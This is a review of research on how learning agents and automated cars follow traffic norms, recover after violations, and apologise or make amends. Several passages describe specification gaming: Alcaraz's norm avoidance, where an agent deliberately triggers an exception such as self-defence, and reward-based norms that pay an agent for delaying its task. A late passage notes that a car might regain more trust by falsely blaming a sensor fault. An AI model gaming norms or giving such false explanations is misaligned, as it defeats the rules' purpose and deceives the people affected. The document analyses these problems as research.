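A filter outside the agent does not help it plan. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of an automated car whose route runs through private property. The filter stops the car at the boundary and makes it turn back, whereas a car that had planned for the norm would have chosen another road at the start.

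Neufeld therefore moved the check into training. The agent receives its usual task rewards and, separately, a fixed penalty whenever the theorem prover shows that its action is forbidden. It learns to put compliance first and to do the task as well as it can within that limit. He proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which behaviour counts as most compliant.

He tested the method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, on a small Pac-Man game with one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more:

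| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Task rewards only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Task rewards and penalties | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Task rewards and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The filter prevented violations but worsened the performance of an agent that had not trained for it. Training with penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them. Combining the two worked best.

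But the penalty was the same for every non-compliant action, so the method could not handle secondary duties. A car that has broken down on a motorway and cannot move violates a prohibition by standing there, whether or not it switches on its warning lights. An agent trained with a single penalty would lose the same amount either way, so it would have no reason to switch them on.

The logic can defeat a secondary duty even when the primary duty is impossible to fulfil. Suppose an agent ought to do *a* and, if it does not, ought to do *b*, but only *b* and *c* are possible. Because the encoding allows the agent only one action at a time, the obligation to do *a* implies that both *b* and *c* are forbidden. That prohibition comes from a strict rule, so it defeats the secondary duty to do *b*.

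### Counting violations

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, confirmed the fault in the merchant game. After training with the single penalty, the merchant took the right route but fought the bandits instead of unloading its goods. Both actions carried the same penalty, and fighting let it keep the goods.

He fixed this by counting how many norms each action breaks. The agent first keeps the actions that it expects to lead to the least non-compliance over the rest of the game. Among these, it keeps the ones that break the fewest norms now, then chooses the one with the highest reward. The merchant now unloaded, because unloading breaks one norm and fighting breaks two. The stranded car would switch on its lights for the same reason.

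Neufeld also changed the definition of a violation. The earlier programs recognised a violation only if they could prove that an action was forbidden. Under the new definition, there is a violation when something is obligatory and the program cannot prove that it is the case. This suits duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. If singing to the bandits also counted as negotiating, the new encoding would accept either singing or unloading, while the old one would have treated an obligation to do one as a ban on the other.

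In a map with four dangerous areas, avoiding the second one forced the merchant through two others. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area and unloaded its goods each time it was attacked, because this led to fewer violations overall.

The method still does not account for how serious a violation is. Its long-term estimate counts the moments at which the agent breaks any norm, so three breaches at one moment count as less than one breach at each of two consecutive moments. Neufeld suggests weighting the violations in future work.

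He also cut training time by about 99.5% by calculating in advance the number of violations for every combination of relevant facts and actions. This calculation took half a second for the merchant game. But 20 true-or-false facts already give about a million combinations, and the German motorway rules needed hundreds of terms. A designer would have to exclude nearly all the combinations before this method could work for a traffic code.

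### Why rewarding compliance failed

The "restraining bolt", introduced by De Giacomo and colleagues in 2019 and named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, gives each norm its own reward. The designer writes each norm as a temporal-logic formula, and the agent earns a reward whenever its behaviour so far satisfies one of the formulas. An agent that has broken the primary norm can therefore still gain by following the secondary duty.

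Conditional norms cause a problem, however, because a formula such as "if there is a pedestrian at the crossing, stop" is also true when there is no pedestrian. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), written by the Vienna researchers, explains that the agent then collects rewards for doing nothing and may learn to delay its task.

Neufeld and colleagues give a small example in which no reward gives the right behaviour. A merchant earns 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it delivers to the market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant earns a reward *r* at every step unless it has just broken the norm. Each point counts for 10% less with every step of delay.

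If the merchant takes the wood anyway, it gains 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, and loses *r* once. To make obedience pay better, the reward must satisfy:

r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1

But the merchant could also stay among the bandits and keep trying to escape, which never works. It would lose 50 points at the end but collect the reward for 15 steps instead of the 10 it needs to finish its task. For finishing to earn more, *r* must be less than about 60.0. Since *r* can't be both above 103.1 and below 60.0, the merchant will either take the wood or waste time.

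The result depends on the discount. If points lost half their value with each step, any reward between about 52 and 6,600 would satisfy both conditions. The team replies that a designer may already have chosen the discount to suit the agent's main task and may not be free to change it.

### One penalty for each norm

Their solution, the normative restraining bolt, penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance. The violation of a norm G(trigger → target) is the opposite formula:

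F(trigger and not target)

This formula is false as long as the trigger is absent, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. In the pacifist version of the merchant game, the bolt contains two violation formulas:

- F(in danger), with a penalty of 5
- F(in danger and attacked and not unloading), with a penalty of 120.

A merchant that stays out of danger loses nothing. One that spends a single step in a dangerous area loses 5 if it unloads and 125 if it fights.

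The merchant trained for 5,000 episodes, or complete runs of the game. The map forced it through the first dangerous area, where it unloaded its goods. It then avoided the second, although it could have collected more resources by going through. The merchant receives a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area even if it unloads, so it still has a reason to stay out. Under the group's weaker temporal-logic standard, it would not receive this penalty if it unloaded.

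An agent can follow these norms only if the software resets its automata after each violation. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between states as events occur, and the software uses one to track each formula. "Eventually in danger" becomes true when the merchant first enters a dangerous area and stays true for the rest of the run, so its automaton can never leave the final state. Without a reset, the merchant would receive the penalty whether or not it entered the second area, and the researchers report that it would have entered it.

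They therefore return the automaton to its initial state after most violations. For an obligation that the agent must meet throughout a period, they return the automaton to the state just before the violation, so that the obligation remains in force.

Repeated penalties can give a car an incentive to return to its lane without a separate secondary norm, as with monitors that reset. A secondary norm matters more when the action it requires does not end the original breach. For example, stopping after a collision does not undo the collision, so the car needs a further penalty for driving on.

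AIhub gives an example from driving. A car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer, the car should slow down to gain more space in front. Although this doesn't restore the gap behind, it lets the car brake more gently later, which makes the short gap less dangerous.

Bolts can also represent exceptions and deadlines. Neufeld and colleagues penalized a merchant agent 100 points for taking wood but added a reward of 100 if it had no wood yet, so it took wood once and then stopped. In another test, the merchant had to reach the market by sunset or lose 50 points, and it learned to take a shorter, less profitable route. A designer could express "return to the lane within four seconds" in the same way.

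The weak point is the size of the penalties, which the researchers found by trial and error. An agent may still break a norm if it gains more by doing so than it loses to the penalty. A traffic code contains hundreds of rules, and changing one penalty can affect how the agent treats the other rules.

### Ordered bolts and what they guarantee

The group's next version, the ordered normative restraining bolt, calculates the penalties instead. The paper on it won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI 2025, a major AI conference. According to AIhub, the method treats each norm as a separate objective and lets the designer rank the norms. An algorithm then finds penalties large enough that an agent that behaves optimally violates the norms as little as possible, giving priority to the higher-ranked ones. The designer can also switch individual norms off and on again.

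In one test, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. It entered a dangerous area once because it had no other way to leave the start of the map. When it next had a choice of routes, it took the safe one and gave up the extra resources on the other.

The guarantee applies only if the agent learns optimal behaviour. In a small grid, a learning program can try every action in every situation many times, but a car will meet situations that its training never covered. The guarantee also covers only the norms the designer wrote, as the designer ranked them. If the designer leaves out the duty to report a collision, the agent can violate the listed norms as little as possible and still fail to report.

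### Learning to switch a norm off

A learning agent can also escape a norm by exploiting its exceptions. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) defines norm avoidance as satisfying the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. Some people reportedly did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns by adopting dogs so that they would be allowed outside.

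His example for machines is another version of Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has an incentive to move next to orange ghosts.

The usual way of calculating a violation encourages this. In Alcaraz's notation, C is −1 if the agent fails to comply with a norm and D is −1 if an exception defeats the norm. Otherwise each is 0. The violation is:

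V = min(0, C − D)

V is −1 if the agent does not comply and no exception applies, and 0 if an exception applies, whoever caused it. An agent that learns only from V therefore receives no penalty for creating an exception.

A car could learn something similar about the solid line. The British exception covers stationary vehicles, so a car that saves time by overtaking might learn to crowd a slow van until its driver stops. The car could then cross the line under the exception.

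Alcaraz proposes that the agent also learn to predict D, so it can tell when its own actions would defeat a norm. The prediction uses the worst value along a path instead of the total. A total would make an agent look more responsible for an exception just because it took a longer route while the exception lasted.

He also defines when non-compliance under an exception is acceptable, using two conditions. The first is that something outside the agent caused the exception and the agent has no compliant path to its goal. The second is that the agent defeated the norm while lawfully pursuing a goal that it could not lawfully reach in any other way. The printed definition requires both conditions, but his explanation treats the second as an excuse for an agent that caused the exception itself. The explanation would therefore excuse someone who wanted a dog anyway, although the definition would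 not.

The first condition may also be stricter than traffic law. If a 30-kilometre detour would let the automated car reach its destination without breaking a rule, Alcaraz's definition would require the detour, even though the stalled van is an outside cause. British law allows crossing only where necessary, but a court would be unlikely to read "necessary" that strictly.

### Obligations derived from expected utility

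In the Vienna group's methods, a designer writes the norms and the agent learns to follow them. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a logic that can derive obligations from the agent's own rewards. In this logic, an agent ought to ensure something if every action with the highest expected utility guarantees it. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

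In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first guarantees B and is worth 7.5 on average. The second leads to a further choice, where the best option guarantees A and is worth 7. The agent therefore ought to ensure B. If the option that guarantees A were worth 10 instead, an agent that continued to act optimally ought to ensure A.

Strategic obligations cover behaviour over time. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure something if every optimal policy guarantees it. A policy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation.

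The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. The city is a grid, and the drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 in any other cell. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in one of the other directions. Since the drone cannot fully control where it goes, its obligations include probabilities, such as a duty to avoid a playground in at least 75% of possible runs.

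A policy also covers the cells the drone reaches by accident, so the definition can produce duties for a drone that is off course. Suppose the wind pushes the drone into a dead-end street, and the only way out leads back through its starting cell. Every optimal policy takes it back, so the drone ought to return to the start with high probability, although it had no such duty before the wind pushed it. The designer does not have to foresee the accident or write a rule for it.

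This resembles a secondary duty, but the drone's position triggers it. The drone would have the same obligation if it had flown into the street on purpose, or if no norm had forbidden it to be there. The derived duties also depend entirely on the rewards. If an automated car were rewarded only for arriving quickly, its optimal policy after hitting the woman at the crossing might be to drive on, and the logic would then imply that it ought to do so.

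Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore let designers state obligations separately from the rewards. One algorithm checks whether the agent has the required strategic obligation and can handle models with tens of thousands of states. Another adjusts the policy to meet the obligation while keeping expected utility as high as possible. The designer must again write down the duty to stop, but does not have to choose a penalty for breaking it.

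### From grid worlds to roads

The evidence for all these methods comes from games and grid worlds. None of the experiments described here used a realistic driving simulation, and Neufeld and colleagues mention driving simulators only as future work. Alcaraz's experiments come closest to driving, using versions of Taxi, a standard toy problem in reinforcement learning.

The number of states is one obstacle. Neufeld shrank Pac-Man's maze from 20 by 11 cells to 5 by 3 for his main test in 2022, because his learning method stored a separate value for every state and could not handle the full game. Restraining bolts add more states because the agent must also track the state of each automaton. Ten norms, each with a two-state automaton, can multiply the number of states by 1,024. Neural networks can estimate values without storing one for every state, but the guarantees assume optimal behaviour,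 which a network may not reach.

An agent that learns by trial and error also needs practice in what to do after a violation, which it gets by committing one. The merchant got this practice because the map forced it through a dangerous area in every episode. As a car learns to avoid collisions, it gets fewer chances to learn what to do after one. Its designers would therefore have to start many training runs just after a simulated collision, with an injured pedestrian on the road and traffic still approaching.

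## Restoring safety after another driver breaks a rule

The learning agents had to make up for their own violations, but an automated car also has to restore a safe gap when another driver pulls in too close. Engineers have been writing this kind of secondary duty into driving specifications since at least 2017, though they usually don't use that term.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car cannot prevent every collision, since other cars may surround it on a motorway and drive into it. RSS therefore requires a car never to cause a collision and to compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

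Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. But RSS is an industry proposal, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out that its rules have no legal basis.

### The safe distance

In RSS, a gap is safe if the car behind can stop in time even when the car in front brakes hard without warning. The minimum safe gap is:

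d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols are:

- v, the speed of the car behind
- u, the speed of the car in front
- ρ, the response time of the car behind
- a, the most that the car behind might accelerate during its response time
- b, the least that it will brake afterwards
- B, the most that the car in front might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 10.25 metres during its response time and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

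The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. Assuming that the car in front could stop instantly would remove the last term and increase the gap to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because larger gaps are safer but can obstruct traffic.

### The proper response to a cut-in

In RSS, the "proper response" is the required reaction to an unsafe gap. In the simplest case, the automated car comes up behind a slower vehicle and the gap falls below the safe distance. For the next half-second, the automated car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

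A cut-in works differently. Suppose another car moves in from the next lane, 15 metres ahead of the automated car, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The other car was already too close lengthways while in its own lane, but this was harmless because the cars were far enough apart sideways. RSS determines the basic response by which distance became unsafe last, in this case the sideways distance, so both drivers must stop moving sideways towards each other. The automated car already complies by keeping to the middle of its lane, but the other driver violates this requirement by continuing to move towards it.

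The basic response therefore doesn't require the automated car to brake. A second layer of rules applies when the other driver has failed to respond properly, and it requires the automated car to carry out an evasive manoeuvre if a legal one exists. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision, assuming the other car carries on as it is, and must end in a safe situation within a planning time the designer chooses. The car may brake, steer or do both, but it must start the manoeuvre in a way that respects its basic duties to everyone else on the road.

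If the automated car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², the situation is safe again about 1.6 seconds after the cut-in. The gap has grown only from 15 to 17.4 metres by then, but that is enough because the automated car has slowed to 15.6 m/s while the other car is still travelling at 20 m/s. The gap has to reach 40.4 metres before the automated car can travel at 20 m/s again.

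If the other driver brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as he has pulled in, it is not enough for the automated car to brake at 4 m/s². The other car would stop 40 metres ahead of where the automated car was at the cut-in, but the automated car would need 60 metres to stop. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 35 metres, so RSS requires it to brake harder than the basic minimum.

These definitions leave a gap because, read literally, they don't require a car to brake and soften the impact when it is certain to hit the one in front. The duty to evade applies only if some legal manoeuvre avoids the collision. If none does, only the basic response remains, and after a cut-in that response concerns sideways movement.

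RSS also covers a driver who comes towards the automated car on the wrong side of the road. Both drivers must then brake to a full stop, but RSS allows the automated car to brake more gently because it is on the correct side.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every driver gave the basic response and nobody braked harder than B, no collisions would occur on a road whose lanes all run the same way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to RSS, with separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

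### Three seconds to rebuild the gap

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, gave the automated car a deadline instead of an action. Their version of the German rule on following distance requires a car to recover the safe distance within three seconds of the start of a cut-in. In simplified form:

G((vehicle ahead in same lane and not O≤3s cut-in starts) → safe distance)

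The operator O ("once") refers to the past, so "O≤3s cut-in starts" means that the vehicle ahead began to cut in within the last three seconds. While that is true, the car behind does not have to keep the safe distance.

Put into words, this is a secondary duty to rebuild the gap, but the formula expresses it as a temporary exception. For three seconds, the car may do anything, including moving closer. If the gap is still too short after that, the car is in breach, and the "always" formula doesn't specify what it should do next. Under RSS, by contrast, the duty continues for as long as the situation is dangerous.

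The three seconds begin when the other car first enters the lane at an angle, so some of that time passes while the car is still straddling the line. If the driver straightens up halfway and then turns in again, this counts as a second cut-in under the formula, and the three seconds start again.

The two specifications also set different safe distances. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the automated car and 10.5 m/s² for the other. At 20 m/s, their formula gives a safe distance of about 7 metres, compared with 40.4 metres for RSS with the values above. The German rule of thumb of half the speed in km/h gives 36 metres. By the 7-metre figure, the driver who pulls in 15 metres ahead leaves a safe gap.

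Another of the formalised German rules forbids braking abruptly without a reason. A gap shorter than the safe distance is one of the accepted reasons, but if the gap is safe and the vehicle ahead holds its speed, braking at more than 2 m/s² counts as unnecessary. An automated car that braked at 4 m/s² after the cut-in, as in the RSS example, would therefore break this rule. A designer who wants to combine RSS with the German rules has to use the same safe distance in both.

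Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from German motorways. Only 62.9% of the vehicles complied with the distance rule, even with its exception for cut-ins. Automated cars will therefore often meet drivers who follow too closely, though the figures don't show how many of the short gaps began with a cut-in. Later work has reused the rule. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, checks a large language model's proposed driving decisions against it.

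### Does RSS let a car help to cause an accident?

In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated several RSS rules into a logic that bases obligations on an agent's best available actions, similar to the one they later used for the drone. They left out the rule that a driver must avoid an accident if he can do so without causing another, because they considered it too vague. This is the rule that matters most after a cut-in, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do define it mathematically, as the duty to carry out an evasive manoeuvre.

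Their main criticism concerns what RSS calls star calculations. The automated car considers its relation to each other vehicle separately and is not responsible for what happens between two others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a car that brakes repeatedly, so that the driver behind has to brake too and a third driver runs into him. The argument has four steps:

1. A car deliberately brings about an accident if its action guarantees the accident and the accident was not already inevitable.
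2. A car refrains from bringing about an accident if it deliberately ensures that it does not bring it about.
3. Since accidents between others are not its concern, RSS allows the car not to refrain, even though it could.
4. In this logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing the thing.

RSS would therefore allow the car to bring about the accident. The fourth step is a theorem of the logic, so the argument depends on the translation into that logic. "Brings about" requires an action that guarantees the accident, while repeated braking usually only makes an accident more likely. The third step also interprets RSS's limit on responsibility as a permission.

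Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already defended star calculations, which consider the automated car and each other vehicle as a separate pair, in the original paper. If each pair yields a limit on the automated car's acceleration, the car can obey all the limits by obeying the strictest. But if RSS also required the car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver in front at the same time. To resolve such conflicts, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation and a different kind of proof.

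Their proof also answers the braking example. If the third driver had kept a safe distance, he could have stopped, so the accident can happen only if he broke the rule. But this defence is weak after a cut-in, when somebody has already broken the rules. Suppose the automated car has a tailgater ten metres behind it and could avoid the car in front by braking at 4 m/s². Under RSS, it could still brake at 8 m/s², and the tailgater would be at fault for the collision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS needs to account for longer chains of events, which seems right for this case.

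As with the drone, the logic can also derive duties the designer has not written. In one example, a car ought to stay behind a slower vehicle but pulls out into the oncoming lane anyway. It then ought to return within two time steps, because staying out leads to a collision.

Such duties may not last, however. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) showed that an agent that ought to achieve something eventually, but does not ensure it now, may no longer have that duty at the next moment, even if it could still ensure it then. This is because the best action available after a poor choice may be a different one. A car that ought to restore a gap could lose its duty this way by delaying. The duty is certain to carry over if the car has chosen one of its best actions and could not yet have restored the gap. RSS avoids the problem because its duty depends on whether the situation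 is still dangerous.

### Predicting the violation

A car that expects a cut-in can begin to respond before it happens. The evasive manoeuvre in RSS relies on a very simple prediction, that the other driver will keep his present acceleration. In 2021, Gressenbuch and Althoff worked on predicting when other road users would break traffic rules. Manas and colleagues now treat "norm-aware" prediction as a research area of its own. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) provides formulas for the dangerous disturbances themselves, using the RSS distance. These formulas mostly use "eventually" and "until" because they describe something that happens at some point, whereas traffic rules use "always".

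Even a short warning helps. If the automated car starts braking at 2 m/s² two seconds before the cut-in, it is doing 16 m/s when the other car cuts in, and the gap is 19 metres instead of 15. The RSS minimum at that speed is 19.4 metres, so the gap is almost safe from the start. However, the car slows down unnecessarily whenever the prediction is wrong. Slowing down early is a precaution rather than a secondary duty, because nobody has broken a rule yet.

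### Recovery planning in AutoAgent0

Braking does not always get a car out of danger. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a system that supervises an existing driving model without retraining it. The system builds its own picture of the scene and scores each path the driving model proposes on criteria including collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses a recovery manoeuvre from a set that includes braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle and reversing. The software tries different distances and speeds for the manoeuvre and checks the resulting paths. If they fail, the vision-language model uses the reasons for the failure to revise the manoeuvre or pick another.

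Recovery planning begins when no acceptable path exists, whoever caused the problem. It therefore also works after another driver breaks a rule, even if the violation is not detected.

The researchers tested the system in simulation on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of unusual driving situations. They added its parts one at a time to a driving model called SparseDriveV2:

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
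|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path checking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With path checking and an improved picture of the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Path checking alone prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because stopping was often the car's best option. Recovery planning got more cars to their destination but nearly tripled collisions compared with the previous version, since moving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. The choice of manoeuvre also mattered. When the system chose at random, the success rate was 73.0%, slightly lower than with no recovery planning.

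In a separate comparison on 160 routes, the success rate of the same driving model fell from 63.8% to 55.6% when the researchers added RSS braking. The full AutoAgent0 system reached 83.8%. The version of RSS they used could only brake when the gap was too short, whereas RSS also lets a car steer out of danger, so this isn't a test of RSS as a whole. Each method drove each route only once.

Recovery planning is too slow for the first response to a cut-in. The vision-language model takes seconds to produce a decision, and at 20 m/s a car travels the 15 metres to the vehicle in front in three-quarters of a second. The car would first need to brake using a fast rule such as RSS, and could use recovery planning afterwards if it got stuck.

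## Apologies, explanations and amends by robots

Recovery planning can get a car moving again, but it doesn't help anyone the car has already harmed. The woman at the crossing still has an injured wrist and may not know why the car hit her. On one view, the response to a breach should therefore include making the scene safe, acknowledging to the people affected what happened, and providing some remedy for the harm.

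### The duty of reparation

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross included reparation, the duty to correct one's past wrongs, in *The Right and the Good* (1930). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists it as one of his five basic duties, along with keeping promises, returning favours, promoting the general good and not harming others. Ross called all five "prima facie" duties, meaning that each counts for or against an action and has to be weighed against the others. He thought reparation usually outweighs the general good. For example, someone who has broken a neighbour's window should pay for it rather than give the money to charity, even if the charity would do slightly more good with it.

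The duty to make amends belongs to whoever did the wrong. If another driver cuts in, the automated car has to rebuild the gap, but the other driver owes any amends. Ross also thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress should still make it up to the person he let down. A justified violation can create a similar duty. For example, if the car rightly swerves over the solid line to avoid hitting the van's driver, an oncoming cyclist who has to ride into a ditch may still be owed amends for a bent wheel.

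Researchers in machine ethics have built health-care programs that weigh duties like Ross's against each other. Reparation, one of Ross's duties, is awkward to program because it depends on the past. The software needs a record of what the machine did, whom it affected and what it has done about it since, whereas a control barrier function can steer a car back into its lane using only the car's present position.

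### Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, programmed a simulated military robot to store a number called "guilt", which rises when the robot does more harm than predicted. The program disables the robot's weapons as the number grows. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the design in detail and point out that the robot does not feel anything.

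Before the robot fires, a separate program called the ethical governor checks the shot against the laws of war and estimates the harm to civilians. Afterwards, the robot estimates the actual harm from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the actual harm exceeds the earlier estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds guilt:

guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the sum of the harms, each multiplied by a weight, plus any criticism from the operator. The designer sets θ, the robot's guilt threshold, at the start of the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions. The formula comes from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty.

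In the worked example, an unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs a target, expecting no harm to civilians, but kills two and badly damages a building. Each civilian casualty has a weight of 1, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance justifies have a weight of 50, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. Arkin and colleagues count each kind of excess as one unit and set a to 0.75. With θ and operator criticism left at zero, the calculation is:

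0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each class of weapon has its own threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. A guilt level of 57.75 exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than estimated. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, though the helicopter can still fly reconnaissance.

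Guilt cannot fall during a mission, even if the robot behaves well. The weapons stay disabled until people review the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor and accepts responsibility for doing so. The adaptor restricts the robot during a mission, unlike the penalties that train a learning agent, which shape the agent's behaviour before it is in use.

Arkin and colleagues tested the adaptor only in simulation and chose the numbers arbitrarily, to show that the design could work. Any real version would also need numbers, and choosing them would involve moral judgements. On a mission of high importance, a is 0.5, and the same two deaths and damage add only 38.5 to the robot's guilt. A single casualty on the robot's own side raises guilt to the maximum. The adaptor's self-assessment adds guilt for wrong estimates rather than for harm itself, so it would have added none if the robot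 had correctly predicted the two deaths and the damage.

The adaptor therefore makes a robot more cautious after a misjudgement. This fulfils a secondary duty, but it is not reparation because it does nothing for the victims. The psychological model it borrows from includes an urge to make restitution, which the adaptor leaves out. A car could use the same mechanism after the collision at the crossing, with its software limiting its speed near crossings until an engineer had found out why it braked late. This would protect other pedestrians, but it would not help the woman.

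### What an apology contains

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) draws on research on people to identify 12 components of an effective apology. Its example is a café server who spills coffee over a customer's book while looking at a phone. The server says sorry, accepts the blame, acknowledges the damage, explains how it happened, admits that it was irresponsible and expresses regret. The server also resolves to keep the phone away, offers to replace the book and asks for forgiveness. The other three components are listening to the customer, showing concern and doing what was promised.

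Robots can offer some kinds of apology, explanation and amends more easily than others. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares messages from robots that make delivery mistakes. One message is "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." In another, the robot explains that a smudge on the cameras confused the system and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. The first sounds more like an apology, but the second gives the person the cause of the mistake and a reason why the next delivery should go better.

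### Experiments on trust repair

Most experiments on robot apologies measure trust, roughly a person's willingness to rely on the robot when it could let them down. Researchers call attempts to restore lost trust "trust repair".

Robots' attempts to repair trust have had little effect in the studies so far. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports on a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared repair strategies with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was statistically significant yet so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful". Results differ between individual studies. In an earlier review, *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies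 repaired trust and three in which they did not.

Repeated mistakes make trust harder to repair. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. A robot should therefore not promise that a mistake won't happen again unless somebody has fixed the cause.

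*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared five ways a robot could respond after repeatedly letting people down in an online task, either by performing badly or by behaving immorally. Compensation was more effective than an apology, a denial, an explanation or silence. It increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced their discomfort. However, losses in an online task are much easier to compensate for than a physical injury.

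Immoral behaviour damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), a master's thesis that tested the same five responses, summarises an explanation from research on people. Observers tend to treat one poor performance as an accident, but one dishonest act as evidence of bad character.

The reason for a breach also affects how well an explanation restores trust. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants carried out a simulated military mission with a partner that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken a faster, riskier route. The first explanation restored trust in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while the second restored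 trust only in its ability. The results were the same whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human.

A car that deliberately crossed a line on the road because its planner ranked progress above the rule might regain more trust by blaming a sensor fault than by giving the true reason. A designer who measured success only by trust would therefore have an incentive to make the car give the false explanation.

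There is little evidence about how long repaired trust lasts. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured the same people's trust at the start, after a success, after a planned failure, after an apology and after a short period of reflection. The apology improved how people felt about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. The reflection period was too short to show whether the effect would last a week. The researchers recommend combining expressions with corrective action. They also suggest that a robot should check its work, ask a person to confirm its decisions or switch to a safer fallback after repeated errors. This is similar to the adaptor's threshold, but the response is more modest.

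Researchers also don't yet know how much the seriousness of the error matters. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to compare humorous and ordinary apologies after minor and serious errors. They expect humour to help after minor errors, but to help less or even backfire after serious ones.

### Can a machine apologise?

A person who apologizes accepts blame and shows that they understand what they did wrong, which is why Harland and colleagues describe apology as a test of moral capacity. A delivery robot that plays the words "I feel terrible about this" has no moral capacity to show, and if it feels nothing, the statement is false.

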